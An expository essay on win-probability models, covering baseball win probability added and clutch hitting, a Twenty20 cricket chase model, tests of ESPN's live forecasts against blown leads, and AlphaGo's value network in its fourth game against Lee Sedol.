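Baseball analysts use win probability after a game to divide credit for the win among the players. In *Player Win Averages*, Mills and Mills (1970) scored about 155,000 plays from the 1969 major-league season this way. They used simulations to estimate a team's chance of winning for nearly 8,000 combinations of inning, score, outs and runners. A player earned Win Points when he raised his team's chance and Loss Points when he lowered it, and an opponent, usually the pitcher, received the same number of points of the opposite kind.

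Their favourite example is Bobby Thomson's home run, which won the 1951 National League pennant for the New York Giants. The Giants were two runs behind in the last half of the ninth inning, with two runners on base and one out. The home team won 264 of 1,000 simulated games from that position, so the home run raised the Giants' chance of winning from 26.4% to 100%. The brothers' scale ran from −1,000 for a visitors' win to +1,000 for a home win, so the home run was worth 1,472 points. Ordinary statistics count it the same as a home run hit by a team trailing by eight.

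A player's Player Win Average was his Win Points divided by all his points, with .500 as the norm. Ron Swoboda of the New York Mets batted a poor .235 in 1969, but his Player Win Average was .571, close to the .582 of his teammate Art Shamsky, who batted .300. The brothers believed they were measuring "clutch ability", a talent for succeeding when it matters most.

Palmer later dropped the ratio and added up the changes, which is how analysts calculate WPA today. The idea did not catch on until the 2000s, when play-by-play records were easier to get and writers such as Dave Studeman took it up on the website The Hardball Times.

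### How much a moment matters

Tom Tango's *leverage index* measures the importance of a situation before anyone knows what will happen in it. Tango explains the calculation in The Hardball Times' *Crucial Situations* (2006) with a simplified example. The home team leads by three runs at the start of the ninth inning, but the visitors have two runners on base and nobody out, and the home team's win probability is 0.841. The batter hits a single 33% of the time, which lowers it to 0.701, and makes an out 67% of the time, which raises it to 0.910. The average size of the change is

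$$0.33\times0.140+0.67\times0.069=0.092$$

The average over all real situations was 0.0346, so the leverage index here is $0.092/0.0346=2.7$. An average situation has an index of 1. According to FanGraphs' *Get to Know*, a guide to the statistic, 10% of situations have an index above 2 and 60% have one below 1.

Tango also scored the inning in which the Chicago Cubs lost a 2003 playoff game. They began it with a 3-0 lead and a 93.6% chance of winning, and ended it with a 1.8% chance. The largest drop, 36.3 percentage points, came on a double by Derrek Lee, at a leverage index of 5.18. On the play before, the Cubs' shortstop mishandled a ground ball, and their chance fell from 79.2% to 68.4%. Tango estimated that a clean play would have raised it to 86.8%. He therefore credited the pitcher and shortstop with 7.6 points for the play up to the error and deducted 18.4 points from the shortstop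 for the error itself. Analysts can divide any play this way if they can estimate the win probability partway through it.

Leverage has a large effect on the WPA totals of relief pitchers, whom managers save for close finishes. Palmer calculated that Mariano Rivera, the New York Yankees' closing pitcher, was worth 54.8 wins more than an average pitcher by WPA, but 35.5 by runs prevented. His average leverage was nearly double that of a typical starting pitcher. The 19 extra wins reflect when the Yankees used him as well as how well he pitched, and a starter of equal ability had no chance to earn them.

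### Is good timing a skill?

Batters do not choose the situations they bat in, so a batter whose WPA is higher than his hitting would predict was either lucky or better under pressure. In *Do Clutch Hitters Exist?*, Cramer (1977) used the Mills brothers' data to find out which. Ordinary hitting, regardless of timing, explained about 80% of the differences between players. Cramer treated the remainder as clutch performance and compared each player's figures for 1969 and 1970. If clutch hitting were a skill, players who did well in one year should have tended to do well in the other. The squared correlation between the two years was .038 for 60 National League players and .055 for 62 American League players, and Cramer concluded that clutch hitting was luck.

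Those figures are weaker evidence than Cramer thought. They correspond to correlations of about 0.2 in magnitude, and with 60 players chance would produce one that large roughly one time in ten, so the data could neither establish nor rule out a modest skill. The baseball writer Bill James (2004), in *Underestimating the Fog*, points out that clutch performance is a difference between two noisy statistics, and that comparing two seasons combines the noise of four such statistics. He argues that random results therefore prove nothing, because the comparison might look random even if the skill were real and important.

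*Clutch Hitting and the Cramer Test* (Birnbaum, 2008) checked whether Cramer's method could detect a clutch skill by applying a version of it to simulated seasons in which players' batting averages really did change in clutch situations. When the standard deviation of the skill was 30 points of batting average (.030), the method detected it in 11 of 14 simulated pairs of seasons. In 14 real pairs, the only significant result was in the wrong direction. Pooling the real data gave 2,057 comparisons and still showed no sign of a skill. A pooled test of that size would almost always detect a standard deviation of 15 points, or one or two extra hits per hundred at-bats, but would usually miss one of 10 points. James was therefore right that a null result needs a check on the method, but this check implies that any clutch skill is small.

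Larger samples also show little consistency in clutch hitting from one season to the next. *Clutch Hitting Revisited* (Cramer and Palmer, 2008) followed about 900 batters over 50 years and found a squared correlation of .002 between consecutive seasons of clutch performance, compared with .43 for OPS, a standard measure of overall hitting. David Ortiz of the Boston Red Sox was famous for his clutch hitting, but in his last six seasons he batted .229, .316, .196, .397, .208 and .273 when the leverage index was above 2.

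In a 2018 study for Baseball Prospectus, however, Palmer and Rob Mains compared 8,963 player-seasons with simulations of identical batters and found 1,828 with clutch scores more than one standard deviation above zero, when they expected 1,422. They attribute the excess to their choice of regular players, who are better than average. But the average season was only 0.08 standard deviations above zero, which would raise the expected number to only about 1,600 if the scores are normally distributed. Real seasons therefore varied slightly more than simulated ones, because of either a small clutch skill or a simplification in the simulation. Mains still concludes in *Clutch hitting on a curve* (2018) that clutch hitting is not a repeatable skill. The Ringer's *Have the Milwaukee Brewers Cracked the Clutchness Code* (2026) reports that when studies do find such a skill, it is typically too small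 to plan around.

Win probability added (WPA) is a good record of which plays changed a team's chances of winning, and a reasonable basis for an award. A club deciding whom to sign should rely on ordinary hitting statistics, because most of what WPA adds to them is luck that will not repeat.

### A model of Twenty20 run chases

All of this assumes that the win probabilities are correct, and cricket shows what happens to players' credit when they are not. In Twenty20 cricket, each side bats once, for at most 120 legal balls or until it loses ten wickets, meaning that ten batters are out. The side batting second knows exactly how many runs it needs to win, and its innings is called a chase. In *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models*, Mishra (2026) models chases using data from 1,162 of them in the Indian Premier League, with a total of 130,029 legal balls.

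The state $s=(b,w,r)$ consists of the balls remaining, the wickets in hand and the runs required. A ball has eight possible outcomes $o$: zero to six runs, or a wicket. A ball that yields $k$ runs leads to $(b-1,w,r-k)$, and a wicket leads to $(b-1,w-1,r)$. If $p_o(s)$ is the probability of each outcome and $s'_o$ the state that follows it, the win probability is

$$V(s)=\sum_o p_o(s)\,V(s'_o)$$

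A completed chase has a value of 1, a tie ½ and a failed chase 0. Since every legal ball reduces $b$ by one, a single backward pass gives the value of every state. Mishra estimates only the outcome probabilities from data, using the required run rate (runs needed per six balls), the wickets in hand and the stage of the innings. Mishra weights recent seasons much more heavily than old ones because scoring has risen.

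The *swing* of a state is the average size of the next change, and dividing it by its average over all balls, 0.0170, gives the leverage index:

$$\text{swing}(s)=\sum_o p_o(s)\,\lvert V(s'_o)-V(s)\rvert$$

Suppose a side needs two runs from the last ball, and the batter scores one run 40% of the time, two or more 30% of the time, and none the other 30%. One run ties the match, which counts as half a win, so $V=0.4\times0.5+0.3\times1=0.5$. The swing is $0.3\times0.5+0.3\times0.5=0.3$, and the leverage index is almost 18. A batter who scores two gains 0.5 of a win and the bowler loses 0.5, while neither gets any credit for a single.

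For ball $t$, the batter's WPA is $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, and the bowler's is the same number with the opposite sign. Over a chase of $n$ balls with result $y$, the intermediate values cancel, as they did in the coin series, and the batting side's total is

$$\big(V(s_1)-V(s_0)\big)+\big(V(s_2)-V(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(y-V(s_{n-1})\big)=y-V(s_0)$$

This holds for any model, so the total can't show whether the model divided the credit correctly within a chase. The total does depend directly on the opening forecast.

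Leverage averages 2.67 in the final over (the last six balls). By batting position, it is highest for the players who bat sixth and seventh, at about 1.3, and falls to 0.24 for the eleventh batter, who usually comes in when the match is already decided.

### Where the forecasts fail

The table compares the model's forecasts with results from the seasons used to fit it.

| Runs needed per over | Average forecast | Share won |
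|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| 6–8 | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| 8–10 | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| 10–12 | 18.3% | 29.4% |
| 12–14 | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| 14–16 | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The forecasts are too extreme. Easy chases fail more often than the model predicts, and difficult ones succeed much more often. The model's Brier score was 0.1489 on 164 matches from 2024 to 2026 that Mishra had held back for testing. A logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve from its inputs to a probability, did better with a score of 0.1404, even though it used only the required run rate and not the wickets in hand.

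Boosted trees using the same three inputs as Mishra's model also did better, with a log loss 0.094 lower. That gap exaggerates the structural fault because the version of Mishra's model tested didn't give extra weight to recent seasons. With the weighting, the gap is 0.037.

The model also gives every batter slightly too much credit and every bowler slightly too little. If the model were right, batters' gains and losses would cancel out over many matches, but their WPA sums to +62.3 wins over the 1,162 chases. The total for each chase is $y-V(s_0)$, so the model underestimated the chasing side's chance of winning before the first ball by an average of $62.3/1162$, or 5.4 percentage points.

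### Runs come in short bursts

Mishra attributes the extreme forecasts to the model's treatment of each ball as independent of the previous ones, given the state. In real chases, a ball that yields more runs than usual tends to be followed by another. The correlation between the runs from neighbouring balls, after adjusting for wickets and the stage of the innings, is 0.044. To see how much of this reflects conditions that last a whole innings, such as an easy pitch, Mishra shuffled the order of the balls within each innings, and the correlation fell to 0.008. The difference of 0.036 must come from the order of the balls, and it shrinks to 0.021 for balls three apart and 0.008 for balls five apart. Wickets, by contrast, are slightly less likely just after another wicket has fallen.

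Bursts and droughts make a side's total more variable. A burst sometimes wins a hard chase and a drought sometimes loses an easy one, which would produce errors in the direction the table shows. Mishra tested this explanation by simulating chases from blocks of consecutive real balls, which preserved the order within each block and the overall frequency of each outcome. With blocks of 20 balls, the average gap between forecasts and results fell 26%, from 0.0613 to 0.0451. Longer blocks did not reduce the gap further.

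The simulation shows that dependence between balls causes part of the error. Mishra regards 26% as a minimum, since every new block breaks the sequence, but the other 74% is still unexplained. Conditions that last all innings may deserve more of the blame than Mishra gives them. They account for only 18% of the correlation between neighbouring balls, but a chase depends on the total from many balls. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between balls $k$ apart and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the runs from one ball, the variance of the total from $n$ balls is

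$$n\sigma^2\left(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\tfrac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right)$$

Over 60 balls, the short bursts raise the variance by about 20%. A constant correlation of 0.008 raises it by 47% because it applies to every pair of balls. Some of that 0.008 may be harmless, since the model already accounts for the required run rate, which Mishra's adjustment leaves out.

Dependence between balls cannot explain the surplus of 62.3 wins. If the model has the right outcome frequencies for a state, the real balls that begin in that state have an average WPA of zero, whatever happened on the balls before them. A surplus therefore requires wrong frequencies in at least one state. Mishra found the frequencies accurate to within 0.02, but only after grouping balls by required run rate, which mixes different stages of the innings and different numbers of wickets. Wides and no-balls are another likely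 source of the surplus, because they give the batting side runs without using up a legal ball and the recursion has no step for them.

### Correcting the credit

Mishra removes the surplus by grouping balls into bands of win probability two percentage points wide and subtracting each band's average WPA from every ball in it. The surplus is near zero when a match is almost decided and reaches 0.0019 wins per ball in close matches, so players who bat mostly in close matches lose the most. Virat Kohli's career total falls from +3.83 wins to +2.25, and the bowler Ravichandran Ashwin's rises from +4.21 to +5.55.

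The correction is reasonable, but it loses some of the exactness for which the model was chosen. A side's corrected WPA no longer adds up to the result minus the starting probability. Two situations with the same win probability also receive the same correction, even if the model's estimate is too low for one and too high for the other.

This matters for Mishra's evidence on clutch performance. M. S. Dhoni, famous for finishing chases, gained 0.017 of a win per ball on 346 balls with a leverage index of at least 2, and almost nothing on the rest. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.004 to 0.032. Five of the 17 batters with enough data had intervals that excluded zero, when chance would produce about one. But the intervals don't account for errors in the model, and Mishra did not test whether the same batters did well in later seasons, a test that clutch hitting failed in baseball.

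### Can one model give fair credit and sound forecasts?

Mishra argues that no model limited to balls, wickets and runs can be well calibrated and also have an expected change of zero on every ball. Suppose two sides each need 20 runs from 12 balls with five wickets in hand, but one has just hit two fours and the other has failed to score from its last two balls. If scoring comes in bursts, the first side has the better chance, but the model has to give both the same value. If the model is well calibrated, that value is the average of their chances. The first side's value will then tend to rise on the next ball and the second side's to fall, so the next batter gets credit or blame for a predictable change. Backward induction makes the expected change zero under the model's own probabilities, but it makes the model less well calibrated.

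The argument is sound for this state, but Mishra is right to call it an empirical finding rather than a theorem. The conflict comes from information that the state leaves out. Mishra tried adding the number of balls the current batter had faced, which did not improve the boosted trees' forecasts, and suggests that scoring bursts behave like a condition that the scoreboard doesn't show. But the results of the last few balls are observable, and a model could record each of the last three as no run, one to three runs, a boundary or a wicket. This would multiply the number of states by 64, but backward induction would still take one pass, and the outcome probabilities could still be estimated partly from similar states. Mishra did not test this change, which should reduce the error from short bursts but not from conditions that last all innings.

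To account for longer-lasting conditions, the model needs other inputs, such as the pitch or the quality of the players. Adding the pitch would make the ratings fairer, because batters would no longer get credit for easy conditions. Adding the batter's ability would improve the forecast but defeat the purpose of the rating, because good batters would average zero, like the stronger side in the coin series when scored on its own values.

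Mishra recommends a calibrated model for the probabilities shown to the public and the backward-induction model for crediting players. The logistic regression on required run rate forecasts better, but it would be useless for credit because a wicket and a ball with no run change the required rate by the same amount, so the batter would lose the same credit for both. The regression is not especially well calibrated either, since its forecasts in the test seasons missed the observed frequencies by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

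The advice is weakest in assuming that errors in the second model hardly affect the players' rankings. Mishra reasons that all players share the bias and that the correction removes most of it, but the correction cut Kohli's total by 41%. A direct check would be to calculate every player's WPA from the boosted trees as well, apply the same correction to both sets of totals and compare the rankings. Small differences would not matter much, since Mishra's intervals do not separate any two adjacent players in the top-ten lists.

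## Basketball: testing a published forecast against blown leads

On 5 November 2019, the Chicago Bulls led the Los Angeles Lakers 85–67 with 4:21 left in the third quarter. The sports network ESPN, which has published live win probabilities for National Basketball Association (NBA) games since the 2017–18 season, gave Chicago a 96.9% chance of winning. Chicago lost 118–112. This loss alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because a team with a 96.9% chance of winning should still lose 3.1% of the time. In *The Blown Lead Paradox*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) work out how often a correct forecast should produce a game like this one, then compare that rate with ESPN's record. ESPN keeps its model private, so outsiders can test only the probabilities it publishes.

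### A moment chosen after the result

The 3.1% applies to forecasts that someone picks without knowing the result, such as all those from the end of the third quarter. But people picked the Bulls' moment once they knew the Bulls had lost, by searching the whole game for the team's highest win probability.

*The New York Knicks and the martingale property of calibrated probability forecasts* (Andrew Gelman, 2026) discusses the same problem after the San Antonio Spurs lost a 2026 NBA finals game that ESPN had given them a 99.6% chance of winning. Forecasts should stay calibrated when they are selected using only information available when they were made. A test can therefore select forecasts that are a team's highest of the game so far, but not the team's highest of the whole game, because identifying that one requires knowing that the team's chances never rose further.

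Teams also have many opportunities to lose a large lead. The winner of every game has to pass 96.9% on its way to 100%, so at least one team reaches that level in each game, and about 3.1% of the teams that reach it should lose. In a regular season of 1,230 games, that makes about 39 blown leads at least as large as Chicago's.

### How often a loser should have reached 90%

The exact benchmark assumes that the forecast is correct at every moment given the information available, which makes it a martingale, and that it moves without jumps.

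Let team A start with a win probability of $p_0$, and let $x$ be some higher level. Imagine a contract that pays 1 if A wins and always trades at the current forecast. A trader buys it at $p_0$ and sells it as soon as the price reaches $x$. If the price never reaches $x$, A must have lost, and the contract is worthless. Trading at fair prices makes no profit on average, so the average proceeds equal the purchase price:

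$$x\,P(\text{A reaches }x)=p_0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{A reaches }x)=\frac{p_0}{x}$$

A team that starts at 50% therefore reaches 90% in $0.5/0.9=55.6\%$ of its games. Once there, it still loses with probability $1-x$, so

$$P(\text{A reaches }x\text{ and loses})=p_0\,\frac{1-x}{x}$$

This is 5.6% for the evenly matched team. The same reasoning applies to team B, which starts at $1-p_0$. Only one team can lose, so the two probabilities add up to the chance that the eventual loser's peak was at least $x$:

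$$P(\text{loser's peak}\ge x)=p_0\,\frac{1-x}{x}+(1-p_0)\,\frac{1-x}{x}=\frac1x-1$$

The starting probability cancels out provided $x$ is at or above the favourite's starting probability, $p_0$. If $x$ is between the two teams' starting probabilities, the favourite begins above $x$, so every loss by the favourite counts and the chance is $(1-p_0)/x$.

| Level $x$ | Chance of losing from that level | Share of games in which the loser reached it |
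|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 96.9% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The favourite in the Chicago game started at 71.2%, so the formula applies and gives 3.2%. This is almost the same as the naive 3.1%, but it is a share of all games, so a season should contain dozens of such losses.

The two columns differ much more at lower levels. The Philadelphia Eagles lost the Super Bowl in February 2023 after ESPN had put their chance of winning as high as 78.4%. A team with that chance loses 21.6% of the time, but the losing team should have reached that level at some point in 27.6% of games. Pipping and Wyner (2025), in *A Paradox of Blown Leads*, looked at 645 NFL games in which bookmakers had the teams within two points of each other. In half of them, an open-source model had put the eventual loser's chance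 of winning at 67% or more at some point. The formula predicts almost exactly that share, so losing after being a two-to-one favourite is not a sign of a collapse.

The mathematics is older than its use on blown leads. Aldous and Shkolnikov (2012), in *Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants*, state a version for any number of contestants who all start at or below some level $b$. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, proves it with another imaginary bet and supposes it has been folklore for generations. The bettor buys a contract on each contestant when its price reaches $b$. Exactly one of these contracts pays 1, so if the bets are fair, an average of $1/b$ contestants must reach $b$. With two teams, the winner always reaches $b$, so the loser does so with probability $1/b-1$.

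Aldous applied the result to betting prices for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, a race in which commentators thought an unusual number of candidates had risen and fallen. The result predicted that five candidates would reach a price of 20%, and five did. It predicted that six would reach 16.6%, and nine did.

### Forecasts that move in jumps

Real forecasts move in jumps. A three-point shot might raise a team from 93% to 97% without the feed ever showing 95%. In the first contract argument, a trader waiting to sell at 95% would then get 97%. The average proceeds must still equal $p_0$, so if some sales bring in more than $x$, there must be fewer sales, which means fewer teams reach $x$. A winner can also go straight from 50% to 100% on the last play, without ever being at $x$ with a chance of losing. Both kinds of jump reduce the number of losers with high peaks, so $1/x-1$ becomes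 an upper bound.

The reduction can be large, as in the best-of-five series of fair coin tosses with $x=0.75$. Side A reaches 2-0, where its win probability is 0.875, in 25% of series. In another 25% it first reaches the level at 2-1, where its win probability is 0.75. In a further 9.4% it reaches the level only by winning the deciding toss, which takes its win probability from 0.5 to 1. The total is 59.4%, compared with $0.5/0.75=66.7\%$ for a continuous forecast. A reaches the level in every series it wins, which is half of them, so it reaches the level and loses in the other 9.4%. Counting both sides, the loser peaks at 0.75 or more in 18.8% of series, well below the bound of 33.3%.

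Even frequent updates miss some of the blown leads that a continuous forecast would show. Gelman simulated 100,000 evenly matched basketball games as random walks and counted how often the losing team's win probability had passed 99%. This happened in 0.72% of games with ten updates a minute and 0.84% with fifty. Gelman guessed that the rate would approach a limit of about 0.85% as updates became more frequent, and saw no reason to expect the same figure from other models. The limit is actually $1/0.99-1=1.01\%$, and it is the same for every correct forecast that moves continuously, provided neither team starts above 99%.

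An excess of high peaks is therefore evidence against a forecast. A shortage may come only from the jumps.

### ESPN's record in football and basketball

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner collected ESPN's forecasts for 1,848 NFL games and 8,276 NBA games from the 2018 to 2024 regular seasons. They gave each game a score between 0 and 1, based on the loser's peak win probability. The score is the share of benchmark games with the same starting probability in which the loser's peak would be lower than in the actual game. The Chicago game scores 0.968. If the benchmark were exact, 5% of games would score 0.95 or more. A score that high normally requires a peak of at least 95.2%.

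For their overall test, they compared the share of games at or above each score with the expected share and took the largest excess. To judge whether chance could explain that excess, they resampled teams within each season, because games that share a team may be related.

| | NFL | NBA |
|---|---|---|
| Largest excess at any score, percentage points | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| p-value of the overall test | 0.736 | below 0.001 |
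| Games in the benchmark's top 5% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Excess in that tail, percentage points (95% interval) | −0.5 (−2.0 to 1.1) | 1.3 (0.4 to 2.3) |

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner detected no departure from the benchmark in the NFL, but in the NBA, the forecasts gave eventual losers high peak win probabilities too often. An excess of 1.3 percentage points amounts to about 108 extra games over the seven seasons. Corrupted records don't explain the pattern, since removing the 16 NBA games in which the feed mistakenly gave the eventual loser a 100% chance reduces the largest excess only from 9.7 to 9.6 points. Leaving out any one season also changes it little.

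The problem also affects less spectacular collapses. The NBA excess is 2.7 points at a score of 0.90, and the figures for the top tenth of scores rule out the largest excess, 9.7 points, in that range. The largest excess must therefore occur at a lower score, where peaks are below about 91%.

A related check compares the result with ESPN's forecast at the moment ESPN first gives a team at least a 95% chance of winning with time still on the clock. This avoids both the selection problem and the effect of jumps. The NBA data contain 8,663 such cases. The forecasts implied that 4.2% of these teams would lose, but 6.5% did, a gap of 2.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 3.2). The cause is unknown, but it could be the model, the information it uses, or the way ESPN converts the model's output into the published numbers.

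The NFL result is weaker evidence in the forecast's favour than its p-value of 0.736 might suggest. A p-value is not the probability that the forecast is correct. The interval for the NFL's tail still allows an excess of 1.1 points, close to the NBA's estimated 1.3. The NFL feed also has fewer updates, with a median of 175 per game against 466 in the NBA, so it probably misses more of the high peaks. One of the NFL's first-crossing checks also found that teams that had just reached 99% lost more often than forecast. They lost 1.6% of the time when the forecasts implied 0.5%, a gap of 1.1 points (interval 0.2 to 2.2).

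As with calibration, a forecast can pass this test without being useful. For example, a forecast that used home teams' long-run winning percentage throughout every game would never give a losing team a 90% chance of winning.

### Checking one moment at a time

The usual way to check live forecasts is to compare those made at fixed points in the game with the final results. In *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction*, Yeh, Rice and Dubin (2020) did this for 1,213 NBA games from the 2018–19 season. At each point they sorted the games by ESPN's forecast for the home team, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared each group's median forecast with the share of games the home team won. Combining these comparisons for all points in the game produces a *calibration surface*, with one axis for time and another for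 the forecast.

Forecasts cluster near 0% and 100% late in the game, so Yeh and colleagues checked the most extreme ones separately. ESPN gave the home team a chance of winning above 99.5% at some point in 555 games, and the home team won 553 of them. It gave the home team a chance below 0.5% in 343 games, and the home team won one of them.

ESPN's forecasts were generally well calibrated by this method, but so was a constant forecast of 59.3%, the home teams' winning percentage over the previous decade. Yeh and colleagues tested whether ESPN's forecasts were also informative by comparing their Brier scores with those of simpler models. One was a logistic regression that used only the score difference and ESPN's pre-game probability. It did slightly better than ESPN for most of the game and worse in the last moments, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The other information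 in ESPN's model had no clear benefit that season.

Inpredictable's *Judging Win Probability Models* (2018) used Brier scores to compare ESPN's NBA forecasts with the website's own, play by play. A correction on 11 February 2018 withdrew its conclusion that ESPN's model overreacted to early scoring. That conclusion was based on a chart in which ESPN's Brier score was worse in the first quarter than before the game, but the pre-game figure was wrong. The originally reported overall scores were close, at 0.162 for Inpredictable and 0.166 for ESPN.

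The reasoning behind the withdrawn claim was sound, because the Brier score of a correct forecast can't get worse on average as a game goes on. If $p_k$ is the forecast after update $k$ and $y$ is the result, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_t-y)^2\right]=p_0(1-p_0)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{t}(p_k-p_{k-1})^2\right]$$

Each change in the forecast lowers the expected Brier score by the average squared size of that change. In the coin series, the first two changes are 0.1875 each, so they lower the score to $0.25-2\times0.1875^2=0.180$, which matches the earlier figure.

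At the end of the game, the forecast equals the result and the Brier score is zero, so the squared changes over a whole game must add up to $p_0(1-p_0)$ on average. A forecast that overreacts and then corrects itself has a larger total. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, develop a check of this kind for forecasts in general. Unlike the blown-lead benchmark, the total for win probabilities is exact however large the jumps are.

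### Passing one test and failing another

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated at every moment and still give far too many losing teams a high peak win probability. Suppose two teams are evenly matched and a forecaster receives ten independent tips about the winner during the game, each correct 90% of the time. After each tip, the forecaster gives the tipped team a 90% chance and ignores all earlier tips. Teams given a 90% chance do win 90% of the time, so a calibration surface would show no error. But any wrong tip gives the eventual loser a 90% forecast, and the chance of at least one wrong tip in ten is $1-0.9^{10}=65\%$, while the benchmark maximum is 11%. A correct forecast would combine the tips, and would seldom return to 90% for a team that most of them had picked to lose.

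The opposite can happen with a forecast that is too cautious. Suppose a forecaster takes the correct continuous probability in an evenly matched game and moves it halfway towards 50%, so that 90% becomes 70%. Teams given 70% then win 90% of the time, and a calibration surface would show this error. The blown-lead test would not detect it, because the loser reaches a published 70% in only 11% of games, below the benchmark's maximum of 43%.

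ESPN's NFL and NBA forecasts seem to show both patterns. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner also ran a check similar to Yeh and colleagues' on their own data, grouping the forecasts into cells by time and probability. They found significant errors in 8 of 197 cells for the NFL forecasts, which had passed the blown-lead test, but in only 2 of 196 for the NBA forecasts, which had failed it.

The contrast is less convincing than it looks. In every cell with a significant error, the home teams had either all won or all lost, while the average forecast was just short of certainty. Resampling a group in which every team won always gives a winning percentage of 100%, so the interval is too narrow. An NFL cell contains about 185 games. If each team in it had a 99.5% chance of winning, the chance that they all won would be about 40%, so a perfect record is poor evidence of an error. Yeh and colleagues used a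 different formula for their intervals, partly because it works better for winning percentages near 0 and 100%.

The NBA's good result also has a simpler explanation than forgotten information. Each cell contains about 830 games, and with 196 cells tested at once, an error near 95% must be almost three percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The 2.3-point gap at first crossings would usually go unnoticed in a single cell. ESPN's forecasts may be overconfident whenever they are near 95%, and the first-crossing check may have found this because it pools more than 8,000 games into one test.

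Pooling the fixed-time forecasts near 95% across the whole game would help separate the two explanations. If teams with these forecasts also lose about two percentage points more often than predicted, the feed's forecasts are too high at that level. If they lose as often as predicted, the error is specific to teams that have just reached that level, which would mean the feed's forecast rises too far and then falls back.

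## Go: a value network that can be confidently wrong

Outsiders can test ESPN's forecasts only on the games that teams play. But researchers can test a program that plays the board game Go by training an opponent to seek out positions where the program's estimate is wrong.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has no dice or hidden information, and a half-point in the usual scoring prevents ties, so under perfect play every position is a certain win for one side. A win probability of 70% therefore reflects the mistakes that imperfect players would make from that position.

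### How AlphaGo's value network learned

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-size board without a handicap. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which rules out backward induction. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo approximated backward induction with neural networks trained in stages.

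One network learned to predict human moves from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games on the KGS Go server. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. A separate *value network* then learned to predict who wins when the improved copy plays both sides. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, so an output of $v$ corresponds to a win probability of $(1+v)/2$. For example, an output of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning.

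Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on complete human games, with every position labelled by the game's winner. The mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on the test positions. Successive positions differ by a single stone and share a result, so the network could memorise how each game ended instead of learning what makes a position good. The effective-sample-size problem is more severe here than in football, with about 184 positions per result instead of 56 plays.

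Silver and colleagues remedied this by generating 30 million games of self-play and keeping one position from each. The number of training positions hardly changed, but the number of game results rose almost 190-fold. The error was now 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the gap had shrunk from 0.18 to 0.008. The fall in the test error is harder to interpret, because the new test positions presumably also came from self-play, where the winner may be easier to predict than in human games. Football analysts can't use the same remedy because far too few football games are played.

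In each of these games, the network trained on human moves chose the moves up to a random turn, the next move was a random legal one, and the improved policy then played both sides to the end. Silver and colleagues recorded only the position just after the random move. The moves up to that point made the recorded positions more varied, while the label still measured the improved policy's results because that policy chose every later move.

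### Combining the network with search

AlphaGo did not simply play the move that led to the highest value. It used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. At each position $s$ in the tree, a simulation follows the move $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a)+u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $P$ is the move's probability according to the network trained on human games. The search therefore begins with moves that a human expert would probably play and gradually concentrates on those with high average evaluations.

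When a simulation reaches a position $s_L$ at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo combines two estimates. One is the value network's output, $v_\theta(s_L)$. The other is the result $z_L$ of a *rollout*, a quick game to the end in which a much simpler policy chooses each move in about two microseconds:

$$V(s_L)=(1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L)+\lambda z_L$$

AlphaGo used $\lambda=0.5$. If the network's output is 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, the combined evaluation is $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times(-1)=-0.3$, which corresponds to a win probability of 35%. The search includes this figure in the average for every move on the path. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

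Silver and colleagues compared versions of AlphaGo on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning. AlphaGo scored 2,890 with both kinds of evaluation, 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. It therefore played worse with only the value network than with only rollouts, which are quick games between two weak players. They consider the two methods complementary because the network approximates the outcome of strong play, while rollouts give exact results for weak play.

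### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won the first three games. In the fourth, Lee played an unexpected move 78 and won when AlphaGo later resigned. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, wrote in posts quoted by NPR (2016) that the program made its mistake at move 79, and that the value network's output "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87".

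Losing from a 70% estimate is unremarkable by itself, so the evidence of an error is Hassabis's statement that move 79 was the mistake. If it was, the estimate stayed too high for up to eight moves. Even then, the estimate may have been right about what the network had learned to predict, which was the result when AlphaGo's own policy plays both sides. AlphaGo's side might well have won 70% of those games from the same position, but in the actual game it faced Lee, who knew how to continue.

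The cause of the error is less certain than the numbers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance that anyone would play Lee's move at 1 in 10,000. A move with such a low $P$ gets few simulations, so AlphaGo had probably hardly examined it in advance. This would explain why AlphaGo did not anticipate the move, but not why its estimate was still 70% at move 79. By then Lee's stone was on the board, so every continuation AlphaGo searched included it. The remaining error must have come from how the program evaluated or searched the moves that followed.

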